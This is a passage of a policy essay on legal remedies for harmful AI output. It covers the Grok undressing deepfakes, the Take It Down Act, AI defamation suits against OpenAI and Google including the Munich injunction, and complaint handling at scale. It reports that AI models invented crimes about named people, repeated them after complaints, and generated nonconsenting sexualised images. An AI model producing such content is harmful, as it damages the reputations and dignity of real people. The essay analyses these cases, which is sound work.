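eSafety said on January 7 that it was investigating complaints. Two days later it announced that it had written to X to ask about the safeguards against misuse, according to Capital Brief's *eSafety raises concerns with X over Grok AI undressing deepfakes*. The number of reports had risen "from almost none to several", eSafety stated. That was very few compared with the flood of images on X. Most victims had presumably not seen the images, did not know about eSafety, or did not want to show such a picture to an official.

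The complaints also had to meet legal thresholds. eSafety assessed reports of possible child abuse material and found that the images did not meet the definition of the most serious class, so it issued no removal notices over them. It was still assessing the reports about images of adults, which had come in only recently. A regulator that can order removal within 24 hours can therefore take much longer to decide whether the law allows it to issue the order.

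Other governments acted in the same weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on January 10 and 11. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission followed on January 26. X restricted the image tool during January. ICMEC Australia's *Grok, guardrails, and the cost of 'move fast' AI* (2026) described the response up to January 16 as largely reactive, with adjusted safeguards, blocks on the feature in some countries, and statements that shifted blame to users. Rintoul's *Australia's internet regulator launches second probe into X* reports that eSafety opened a second investigation of X and Grok.

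Pressure from several governments at once probably did more to change Grok than any single complaint. A company can resist one regulator for a long time. Emails in eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026) describe an older dispute over eSafety's demand that X provide information about child sexual exploitation material. X challenged the demand in court and lost, then lost again on appeal. eSafety is now seeking penalties because it says X never fully complied, and X is again arguing in its defence that the demand was invalid.

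#### The Take It Down Act

The United States has a law written for this kind of harm, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. Its criminal ban on knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, real or synthetic, applied immediately, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Platforms had another year to set up a way for victims to demand removal. This part of the law helps victims most, but it took effect four months too late for the first wave.

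Inside Privacy's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove the image and identical copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. In a signed request, the victim says where the image is, states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and gives her contact details. She does not have to prove who made the image or how. National Law Review reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has urged platforms to accept requests from people without an account and to give each request a tracking number. If a platform ignores her, she can complain through a website to the FTC (2026), but the law does not let her sue the platform.

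The penalty can reach $53,088 per offence, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. A platform that ignored 1,000 requests could therefore owe up to about $53 million.

The rule covers AI-generated images, but only intimate ones, which broadly means nudity or sexual acts. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear. These can be just as humiliating, but the 48-hour rule would not cover them. The rule applies to sites that mainly carry content from users, such as X, but probably not to an app in which a model makes an image for a single user. It also doesn't require the maker of a model to stop it from producing the same picture again. Another user can type the same request, and the new picture will not be an identical copy.

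The FTC has also started to look at the tools, and has sent warning letters to 12 websites that offer to make a person in a photograph appear naked. This is more useful than removing the pictures one by one, but it depends on the agency's priorities, because victims have no right to demand it.

### Speed and the risk of censorship

Deadlines of 24 or 48 hours suit intimate images because a reviewer can usually see what is wrong with the picture, and hardly anyone has a good reason to publish a fake nude of a real person. But critics cited in Gizmodo's *FTC's Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* call the American rule a disaster for free speech. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, and gives the person who posted it no right to appeal. A platform that has two days to decide and risks a $53,088 fine will tend to remove whatever people report.

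Applying the same rule to false statements would be a serious mistake. A minister could report a chatbot's accurate answer about his conviction as false, and the provider would have only 48 hours to find the court record or block the answer.

Who appoints the decision-makers also matters more when they rule on what is true. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be completely independent of the government. NDTV's *3 Grievance Appellate Committees By Centre After Amendments To IT Rules* reported that India's government appointed the members of its committees. Many posts on Indian social media criticise that government. *The Grievance Appellate Committee*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, says the group had to file a freedom of information request to ask for the committees' reasoned orders and the names of the companies involved. Singapore's commission can block whole sites and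 will later handle false material. In Russia, people have gone to prison for spreading "false information" about the army, and an official who takes complaints about inaccurate AI output there could become another censor.

Defenders of these offices can reply that without them the company decides, and that nobody elected the company and it has its own reasons to block or keep an answer. This is true, and a victim of the Grok images would rightly prefer a state that can act. This supports giving the state power over clearly defined harms, but not letting it settle every dispute about facts.

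The financial ombudsman avoids most of this danger because governments rarely care whether a particular customer gets her money back. An AI ombudsman could stay close to that model by deciding complaints from private people about their own losses and about false claims made about them, and refusing complaints from ministers and officials about their public work. It would publish its decisions without the complainants' names. It would also be far cheaper than an oversight board, since £1,174 is about a thousandth of what Meta has given its board per decision.

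The limited right of appeal would need to change, however. Having a court check only the procedure is acceptable when the dispute is over a £400 refund, but an order that stops a model from telling millions of users something about a named person affects people who took no part in the case. The provider should be able to ask a judge to decide whether the statement is true, and so should a newspaper whose report the order would keep out of the model's answers.

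## Taking a false statement to court

Judges have long ruled on whether statements about named people are true, mostly in suits for defamation (called libel when the statement is written). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, counts nine such claims over AI output filed in American courts by June 2026. None appears to have led to an award of damages. In Germany, two publishers took less than four months to get a court order forbidding Google to repeat its AI's claims that they ran scams.

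### What the claimant has to prove

The rules vary between countries and between American states, but these elements are typical of American law.

| Element | Why companies dispute it for outputs |
|---|---|
| A false statement of fact that damages a reputation | Warnings tell readers that answers may be wrong |
| It is about the claimant | The model may have merged two people with similar names |
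| Someone else received it | Chats are private, and the claimant may be the only known reader |
| The company was at fault | No employee wrote the sentence or saw it before the user did |
| Harm | Readers may have doubted the answer, and those who believed it rarely tell the claimant |

The passenger cannot use defamation law, because the false answer was about refunds, not her. The rejected applicant probably cannot either, because a low score is closer to an opinion than to a false statement of fact.

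Holmen would have to show that someone other than himself received the murder story, since an accusation that reaches only its victim isn't defamation.

An output can also be partly true. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had sold them without registration but left the fraud claims for trial, and he settled without admitting anything. He has sued Google and X, alleging that their AI products reported that a court had ruled he committed fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that newspapers often face similar claims over summaries that overstate what a real document contains.

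### Walters v. OpenAI

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023 over a ChatGPT response to the journalist Fred Riehl that falsely accused Walters of embezzlement. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI argued that Riehl did not and could not understand the statement as defamatory. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). In May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

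Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact after seeing its warning that it couldn't open the document. Cason also found that Riehl himself did not believe the answer.

She also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent things. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that this particular answer would probably be false, and he had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently. He also conceded that he had lost nothing, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, which Georgia law requires of anyone seeking punitive damages.

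Companies can rely on this decision less than its result suggests. It comes from a trial court, so it binds no other court, and it concerned a single reader who was unusually well placed to check the statement. By contrast, a hospital that withdraws a nurse's job offer because of a chatbot's answer has clearly believed it. Some states don't require the reader to believe the statement. In Delaware, a reader only has to understand it as defamatory.

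The reasoning about fault is a greater obstacle because it could defeat almost anyone who sues over an error the company didn't know about. Later claimants have therefore focused on what happened after they complained.

### How a complaint changes fault

A private person in the United States normally has to prove only negligence to recover her actual losses. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence of actual malice must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The Supreme Court adopted the actual malice rule in 1964 to protect criticism of public officials.

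A court can't examine a model's state of mind, so the claimant has to prove what people at the company knew. Complaining to the company can supply this proof, the law professor Eugene Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). Until someone complains, the staff know only that their model makes mistakes in general. If they then learn that it falsely calls a particular man a rapist and do nothing, they may be acting with actual malice.

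Complaints can be better evidence against AI companies than against newspapers. A letter that reaches an editor after publication cannot show what the editor knew beforehand. But a model generates the accusation again for each new reader, so every answer after the complaint is arguably a new publication by a company that now knows about it.

#### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, says he first complained to Google in December 2023. He posted on X about false statements by Bard, then the company's chatbot, and tagged Google's chief executive. An employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation.

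Google's legal department received two letters from Starbuck, on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made afterward, between August 14 and October 17. They include accusations that he had raped a minor, been convicted of assault and shot a man in the leg. Google replied that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements, and that his suit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

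On July 24, 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the claimant could possibly win, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed anyone. Federal courts apply a stricter test, which requires the claim to be plausible.

The judge had not seen the two letters and did not know which false statements they mentioned, if any. She reasoned that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements and reached people who were responsible for the AI's outputs and could have acted, but did nothing. Starbuck still has to prove this or something similar. He has to show actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication, so proof that Google as an organisation received a letter won't be enough.

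Starbuck also has to prove that other people received the statements. For now, Adams inferred this from Starbuck's allegation, based on the chatbot's own answer, that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him. Two people had also approached Starbuck about what Google's AI had told them. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying them would probably be a problem.

Even the basic question remains open, because Google accepted only for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

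#### Keene v. Google

James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his allegations about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. He alleges that in May 2025 they stated that he was serving life without parole, and later that he had been sentenced for murdering three women. He complained twice in May and again after June 27. He says Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

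In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of Keene's case proceed. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene has to prove actual malice. On October 14, Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that false summaries had continued until at least September 28, sixteen months after he first complained.

Keene will find it harder to win on some of the newer statements. He went to prison for dealing drugs, so a summary that calls him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" exaggerates something true, and American courts overlook errors that leave the gist of a statement accurate. His best allegation is that on June 15, 2026, an Overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence. If he can prove both the repeated statement and the apology, he can show that Google knew of this falsehood a year before its AI repeated it.

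#### What a complaint doesn't prove

A complainant's denial alone rarely proves that the company knew the truth, because guilty people deny accusations too. She should therefore send the company her record of the answer and any evidence that it is false. She should send the complaint both through the company's official form and to its legal department, so that the company can't easily claim it went to the wrong place.

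The company may also reply that it tried to fix the problem, tested the fix and believed it had worked. If so, and the model later repeats the statement, the company is more likely to have been careless than reckless. A public figure could not win by proving only carelessness, but a private person might.

Fault is harder to decide when the accusation changes. A company told that its model calls someone a murderer hasn't obviously been warned that the model will later call him a gun dealer. But if every invention required a new complaint, a company whose model invented a different crime each week might never be at fault. Once a company knows that its model keeps inventing crimes about one person, courts should treat that knowledge as sufficient warning about the next one.

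### A private business with cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, doesn't appear to be a public figure, so it may need to prove only negligence. It can also point to specific customers it lost. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had learned from Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but no such lawsuit existed.

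The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the facts in Wolf River's suit considerably stronger than those in some earlier cases. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had told them the story was false. Wolf River also says that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim. If that is right, Google could have caught the error by checking its summary against those pages. Wolf River can therefore explain what a careful company would have done, which Walters could not do.

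The amount lost will be harder to prove. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The specific lost contracts in its complaint total many hundreds of thousands of dollars. For the rest, it has to show that customers left because of the Overview and not because of prices or interest rates.

Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) gave Google 21 days to respond, but the parties spent most of a year disputing which court should hear the case. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. On January 9, 2026, a federal judge sent it back to the Minnesota court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. No ruling on the merits appears to have followed.

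### The Munich order against Google

Two related Munich publishing companies sought a court order to stop false statements about them in Google's AI Overviews. They did not ask for money. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the companies' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also listed signs of the supposed scam and advised readers how to respond. The AI had apparently confused the publishers with unrelated companies.

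The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on February 2. ASIS International passes on a report that Google did not correct the information afterwards, but the judgment by LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court, shows that Google replied the same day. It said it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint there. On February 10 a search still produced a largely similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The Overview later changed to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

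On May 28 the German court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating most of the disputed claims. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Schneier and Sanders date this ruling to June.

#### Why the summary counted as Google's own statement

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it merely helps people find pages that others wrote. The Munich court decided that an Overview is different because Google's AI had evaluated the pages, written an answer in its own words and organised it under its own headings. Above all, the answer linked the publishers to companies that none of the linked pages associated with them.

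The court attributed the answer to Google because Google controls the AI and its algorithms. It added that making Google liable for Overviews would not endanger search engines, since people can use the internet without Overviews. The court also considered that if it treated Overviews like search results, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because no website had made the claim. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* stresses this point.

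#### An order without fault

German law lets people stop an unlawful attack on their reputation even if nobody was at fault, so notice mattered less than in the American cases. The court did not need to decide whether Google might have to check an Overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. After those complaints, Google could not limit itself to obvious violations, since it could compare the summary with its sources without contacting anyone.

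The publishers also had an advantage over claimants in the United States, who generally have to prove that a statement on a matter of public concern is false. In Munich, Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were probably true. It relied on angry customer reviews, which the court considered insufficient because nobody had verified them.

This is convincing for the invented link to other companies, but less so for the claim that customers could not reach the publisher by phone. If many reviewers report this problem, readers benefit from an accurate summary of their complaints. A search company that must verify each review may leave criticism out whenever a business sends it a letter. Google could reduce this risk by attributing such claims to the reviewers instead of presenting them as facts.

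By the time of the hearing, Google no longer displayed the disputed text, so it argued that an order was unnecessary. The court disagreed because the algorithm might produce the text again and Google had not signed a promise to pay a penalty if that happened. This reasoning suits AI outputs well, because an answer that has disappeared may come back.

However, the order gives the publishers no damages and does not require Google to inform anyone who read the false summary. A German court can fine a company for breaching such an order only if the company was at fault, so Google could defend itself by showing that it had taken every reasonable step to prevent a repetition. ASIS International reports that Google plans to appeal, but no appeal decision appears to have followed by early December 2026. If the order is overturned, the publishers may have to compensate Google for losses the order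 caused.

Other German courts may well apply the same reasoning to chatbots. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a provisional order against xAI over a false statement by Grok about the campaign group Campact. Also, when a chatbot answers without web search, its provider has no other authors to attribute the statement to.

American judges are much more reluctant than German ones to forbid a statement before trial, because doing so might suppress lawful speech. Many will order a defendant not to repeat a statement, but only after a court has found it defamatory. An American who wants only a correction may therefore have to win a lawsuit first. The German procedure is far better for her, although a judge who decides quickly from written statements will sometimes block something true.

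### Warnings as a defence

In Keene's case, Google argued that ordinary users would not believe its Overviews conveyed facts because of their disclaimers, according to Mealey's' *Google* (2026). Durkin did not accept this at the first stage because the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. In Starbuck's case, Adams also left the question for later. She wanted to know how the warning was worded, how prominent it was and whether the people who searched for Starbuck had seen it.

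The Munich court went further and rejected the defence, comparing an Overview to a newspaper headline that many people read without reading the article. It also said that Overviews would be much less useful if people had to open every link before believing the summary.

In a post listed on Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. A woman can still lose her job if someone tells her employer, "I may be wrong, but I think she steals." A general warning about errors appears beside both true and false answers, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

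Courts should give a specific warning like the one Riehl received more weight than a general warning that answers can contain mistakes, because the specific warning told him why that answer was unreliable. They should give a general warning very little weight once the company has learned that a particular claim is false, because the warning is no substitute for acting on a known mistake.

### Whether Section 230 protects AI companies

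Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, a person defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue its author but not Facebook, even if Facebook ignored her complaints. If Section 230 covered AI outputs, Starbuck's and Keene's complaints would make no difference.

Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You* that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act offers no protection for AI-generated content. The law does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes a new accusation seems to fit that description.

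The opposing argument is that a model only recombines what other people wrote, at a user's request. This is reasonable when a summary accurately repeats a defamatory web page, but weak in Wolf River's case if no source contained the claim. Grybniak's suits are harder because most of the disputed answers came from real documents. A court could protect Google and X for repeating the SEC's accusation but hold them responsible for adding a nonexistent court ruling.

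TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* notes that no American court has resolved the question for a search company's own AI-generated statements. In its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit, Google based its arguments on publication, actual malice and damages, and did not invoke Section 230.

The best argument for immunity is that liability would give AI companies a reason to block true statements that people complain about. In 1997 a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that if services became liable once someone complained, they would have the same incentive to remove whatever people complained about.

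Immunity for AI providers would do more damage than immunity for social media companies. Someone harmed by an invented output would have no one to sue, whereas the victim of a false post can still sue the person who wrote it. The fault requirement already gives companies some protection against unfounded complaints. A provider that investigates a complaint and finds a court record supporting its model's statement has not acted recklessly, and probably not negligently either.

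### What claimants have obtained

| Case | Time taken | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | 23 months from filing to judgment | OpenAI won |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Just over 3 months from filing to settlement | Settled |
| Starbuck v. Google | 9 months from filing to the ruling on dismissal | Continuing; no finding of liability |
| Keene v. Google | About a year in federal court before the ruling on dismissal | Continuing in part |
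| Wolf River v. Google | 10 months from filing until the return to state court | No known ruling on the merits |
| Munich publishers v. Google | 115 days from the warning letter to the order | Injunction granted; Google plans to appeal |

Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The two sides settled that August on undisclosed financial terms, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* contrasts the settlement with Google's decision to contest Starbuck's second suit. The settlement sets no precedent, and few victims could expect a similar offer. Starbuck had a large following and a record of successful campaigns against big companies, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative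 Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

The sums claimants demand are a poor guide to what they might receive. In the amended complaint, Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page and for "$250.000.000" further on, without explaining the difference.

The claimants have not published their legal costs. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and spends 300 hours on a case before the ruling on dismissal, the claimant owes $120,000 before seeing any of the company's internal documents. Lawyers sometimes work for a share of the damages instead. That may appeal to them when a claim is as large as Wolf River's, but not when the claimant is a nurse who lost one job offer or someone who only wants a correction. Many states also have laws against suits meant to silence critics, and under these laws a claimant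 who loses early may have to pay the company's lawyers too.

In Germany the loser pays most of the costs, and the legal fees a winner can recover depend on the value of the dispute, so a claimant can estimate the financial risk before suing. The Munich court rejected two of the publishers' requests, including one to stop Google from stating that they worked with a particular debt collector, so it ordered Google to pay only 80% of both the court costs and the publishers' legal fees.

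## Whether these procedures can cope with general-purpose models

Few people can afford to sue an AI company, so complaint procedures will have to settle most disputes over outputs. Banks and social media platforms use such procedures to handle a few familiar kinds of complaint about services they control. But general-purpose models answer billions of questions on almost any subject and run inside thousands of other companies' products.

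### How many answers are wrong

Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google's AI Overviews produce 16,000 wrong answers every second. They start from more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 160,000 a second, and apply an error rate of 10%.

The multiplication is right, but it assumes that every search produces a summary. Pew Research Center found summaries on 18% of Google searches in March 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported that the share had reached 43% by July 2026 according to one analytics firm, and 48% according to another. At the later shares and an error rate of 9%, there would be 6,000 to 7,000 wrong summaries a second. Chandler's *Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives a similar figure of up to 225 billion a year.

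The error rate comes from a test by the AI startup Oumi for the New York Times, described in The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi examined 4,326 searches and found 85% of the summaries correct in October and 91% in February, after Google had switched to a newer model. The questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so ordinary searches may produce fewer errors. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also checked the answers with an AI model, which can also be wrong.

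A SimpleQA question has one short answer, while a summary can contain many claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches from the United States and splits the summaries that appeared into 98,020 claims, roughly 13 per summary. Judging by the page text that could be retrieved, the cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, or about one for every two summaries, and did not address another 7.0%. Some of the contradicted claims may still be true, because the cited page can be wrong.

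None of these figures measures harm. In one of the errors in Oumi's test, Google said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. By contrast, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. A complaints office needs to know how common errors like the one about MacIsaac are, and nobody appears to have measured that.

### How many reviewers the complaints would need

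Suppose, for illustration, that AI models give 10 billion answers a day. Google's summaries and ChatGPT alone could plausibly account for that many. Google handles 16 billion searches a day, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), so summaries on 43% of them would make about 7 billion. ChatGPT's users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

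Suppose that one answer in a million harms a named person, that 1% of these harmful answers lead to a complaint, and that each complaint takes two hours of staff time. Ten billion answers a day would then produce 10,000 harmful answers and 100 complaints a day, or 36,500 complaints a year. Handling them would take 73,000 hours, or about 46 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year each.

Any of the four assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten.

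| Change to the illustration | Complaints a year | Reviewers | Harmful answers a year without a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36,500 | 46 | 3.61 million |
| Ten times as many answers, or ten times the rate of harm | 365,000 | 456 | 36.1 million |
| A tenth as many answers, or a tenth the rate of harm | 3,650 | 5 | 0.36 million |
| 10% of harmful answers lead to a complaint | 365,000 | 456 | 3.29 million |
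| 0.1% lead to a complaint | 3,650 | 5 | 3.65 million |
| 20 hours per complaint | 36,500 | 456 | 3.61 million |
| 12 minutes per complaint | 36,500 | 5 | 3.61 million |

Large companies could afford 456 reviewers between them, at a total of $46 million a year if each cost $100,000. Social media platforms already decide tens of millions of internal complaints every six months. Staffing becomes the limit when several assumptions are too low at once. The work would need about 4,600 reviewers if there were ten times as many harmful answers and ten times the share of them led to complaints, and 46,000 if each complaint also took 20 hours. At any of these volumes, a panel like Meta's Oversight Board, which has made little more than 200 decisions so far, could take only test cases.

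Averages also don't show sudden peaks in complaints. Forty-six reviewers can handle 36,800 complaints a year, only 300 more than arrive. If one faulty update brought 3,000 extra complaints, they would need ten years to clear the backlog, while fifty-five reviewers would need less than five months.

In the original illustration, the main limit is that people don't complain, often because they never learn of the harm. More reviewers would not help with the 3.6 million harmful answers that nobody reports. People also can't reliably discover the harm by searching for their own names. Xu and colleagues found summaries on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of other searches. An employer who asks whether a woman has ever been in prison may therefore get a summary that she doesn't see when she types in her name.

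A provider can regularly test its model with questions about private people to learn whether it needs better ways to find errors or more staff to review complaints. If the tests keep revealing false accusations that nobody has reported, and few complaints are waiting, the provider should spend money on finding errors before it hires more reviewers.

The developers of Apertus, a family of Swiss models that anyone can download, ran a test of this kind before releasing a new version. They tried to get the models to accept an invented lawsuit against a private person as real and to write partly false biographies. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the models mostly refused or added disclaimers, but results varied widely between names and languages. The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in the one tested language with little training data. The developers released them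 because they did better than other commonly used downloadable models. That comparison is a reasonable way to choose between models, but it doesn't help someone whose name still produces a false answer.

#### Software that sorts or decides complaints

Software can read every complaint within seconds of its arrival and flag the urgent ones. Suppose 1% of the 36,500 complaints are urgent, and the software flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff who read the flagged complaints first would find 328 of the 365 urgent ones after reading about 2,100. The other 37 would be in the ordinary queue, which people must still read. Even so, this is much better than taking complaints in order of arrival.

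Using a language model to decide complaints is riskier. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract organisations' responses to AI incidents from news articles. A second AI model checked the 375 statements extracted from a sample of 100 articles and rated 86.7% of them faithful to the source. Most of the unfaithful statements left out a hedge or an attribution, and errors were concentrated in non-English articles.

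Dropping an attribution is an especially serious mistake when handling a complaint about a false accusation, because it turns "a customer alleges that the plumber cheated her" into "the plumber cheated a customer". If a decision depended on four such statements and the errors were independent, all four would be right only 57% of the time. Newer models may do better, and extracting facts is a different task from deciding a case. But no AI company appears to have published how often software and trained reviewers reach the same decision on complaints about outputs.

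The savings could also be smaller than they look. Suppose nine complaints in ten take half an hour and the tenth takes 15.5 hours. The average is still two hours, but the difficult tenth takes 78% of the staff's time. Software that decided every easy complaint correctly would replace only about 10 of the 46 reviewers.

A provider could reasonably let software grant a private person a narrow, temporary block on an accusation when it finds no source for the claim. A person should review every case before a refusal and make every decision about a public figure, because mistakes in these cases do the most damage. The model that produced the accusation should not judge the complaint, because it is likely to rate its own claim as plausible.

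#### One repair for many complaints

The change of model between Oumi's two tests cut the share of wrong summaries from 15% to 9% without anyone handling a complaint. However, the share of correct summaries that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, which made the newer summaries harder to check. A provider that makes a broad repair therefore has to test for side effects as well as for the error it set out to fix.

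Grouping works best when the complaints clearly have one cause. If an airline's chatbot has told 10,000 passengers the same wrong refund rule, one correction stops the error, and one decision can settle what the airline owes each of them.

Complaints that look alike can have different causes. A model may call one man a murderer because it confuses him with a namesake, and another because it has no information about him and invents some. A repair that separates namesakes would help only the first. Better sources would not solve everything either, because Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited pages had little to do with whether the summary matched them. A provider can develop one repair for a whole group of complaints, but causes may differ within the group, so it should test the result separately for each complainant before closing any of the complaints.

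### Who can fix a fault in someone else's product

An error in the airline's chatbot may come from the airline's instructions, a supplier's software or the provider's model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studies such chains of companies and distinguishes four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm. Repair corrects it and aims to return the harmed person to their earlier position. Reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Each response requires someone who can carry it out, and any companies whose help is needed must agree or be put under enough pressure.

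In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses software to predict which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software relies on patient records, which include doctors' dictation transcribed by another company's speech model. An update improves the speech model overall but makes it worse at transcribing a few medical terms spoken with certain accents. The sepsis predictions become unreliable, and doctors respond more slowly to some patients in danger. The hospital blames the sepsis software, whose maker may not know the speech model exists. The speech company may never learn of the harm and has little reason to look for it.

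Who could put this right, and who has reason to, depends on the market:

| Market | Who could fix the fault | Who has reason to |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical integration: one company supplies the records system and all the models | That company, which can trace the fault through its own products | The company, if the harm is widespread or a regulator steps in, but it gains little by admitting fault to one hospital |
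| Horizontal integration: one company supplies all the models, and another the records system | The model company; the records company may notice a harmful update but can't reverse it | The hospital, which may have to give up a whole bundle of models to escape one of them |
| Free market: many independent companies | Possibly nobody, if the companies don't know of one another | The suppliers the hospital deals with, since it can easily switch to others |

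ChatGPT resembles the vertically integrated case, because OpenAI controls both the model and the product. The airline's chatbot is closer to horizontal integration, since a few providers supply models to many businesses. The airline sees the wrong answers, but only the provider can change the model. Switching suppliers may not help, because a new chatbot can run on the same model as the old one, just as new sepsis software could depend on the same speech model.

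The study is a conceptual analysis with no interviews or fieldwork, so it can show where a remedy might fail but not how often that happens.

#### A duty to pass complaints on

Hopkins and colleagues warn that harmed people may be passed from one technical support channel to another without result. A law could instead require the deployer to accept the complaint, answer it, and forward to the provider any fault it can't fix. An airline passenger, for example, would then deal only with the airline, and the provider would hear about errors it has no other way of discovering.

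Such a duty raises three practical problems. A small shop may not know how to tell whether the model or the shop's own instructions caused an error, customers may not want the provider to see their health questions, and providers could receive thousands of complaints about errors that deployers' instructions caused. A simple test would reduce all three problems. The deployer, or the company that built its chatbot, could put the same question to the model several times without the deployer's instructions. If the error disappears, the deployer should fix its own product. If it persists, the deployer should forward the question, the answer and the model version, leaving out the customer's name unless the complaint is about what the model says about them.

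In return, providers should have a duty to warn deployers of known faults and coming updates, and to keep the previous version available for a while so that deployers can go back to it. The maker of the sepsis software would have been much more likely to find the cause if it had known when the speech model was updated. The deployer must also remain responsible for replying to the complainant, or it could easily get rid of her by forwarding her complaint.

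#### Models that people download

In 2025 Google's downloadable model Gemma invented sexual assault allegations against the US senator Marsha Blackburn. Google replied that Gemma was meant for developers and researchers, not for factual questions, according to Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025). Google also removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers. In *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), the senator's office objected that developers had already built the same model into hundreds of applications. Blackburn is hardly neutral, and she also accused Google of bias against conservatives. But she is right that removing a model from one website does not affect the copies on other people's computers.

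The developers of Apertus try to replace copies that users have already downloaded by publishing new versions. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, they respond to requests to delete personal data by changing the filters on their training data, release new weights at least twice a year, and urge users to update every six months. Someone whose request just misses a release may wait half a year for the next one, and a user who never updates keeps the old model indefinitely.

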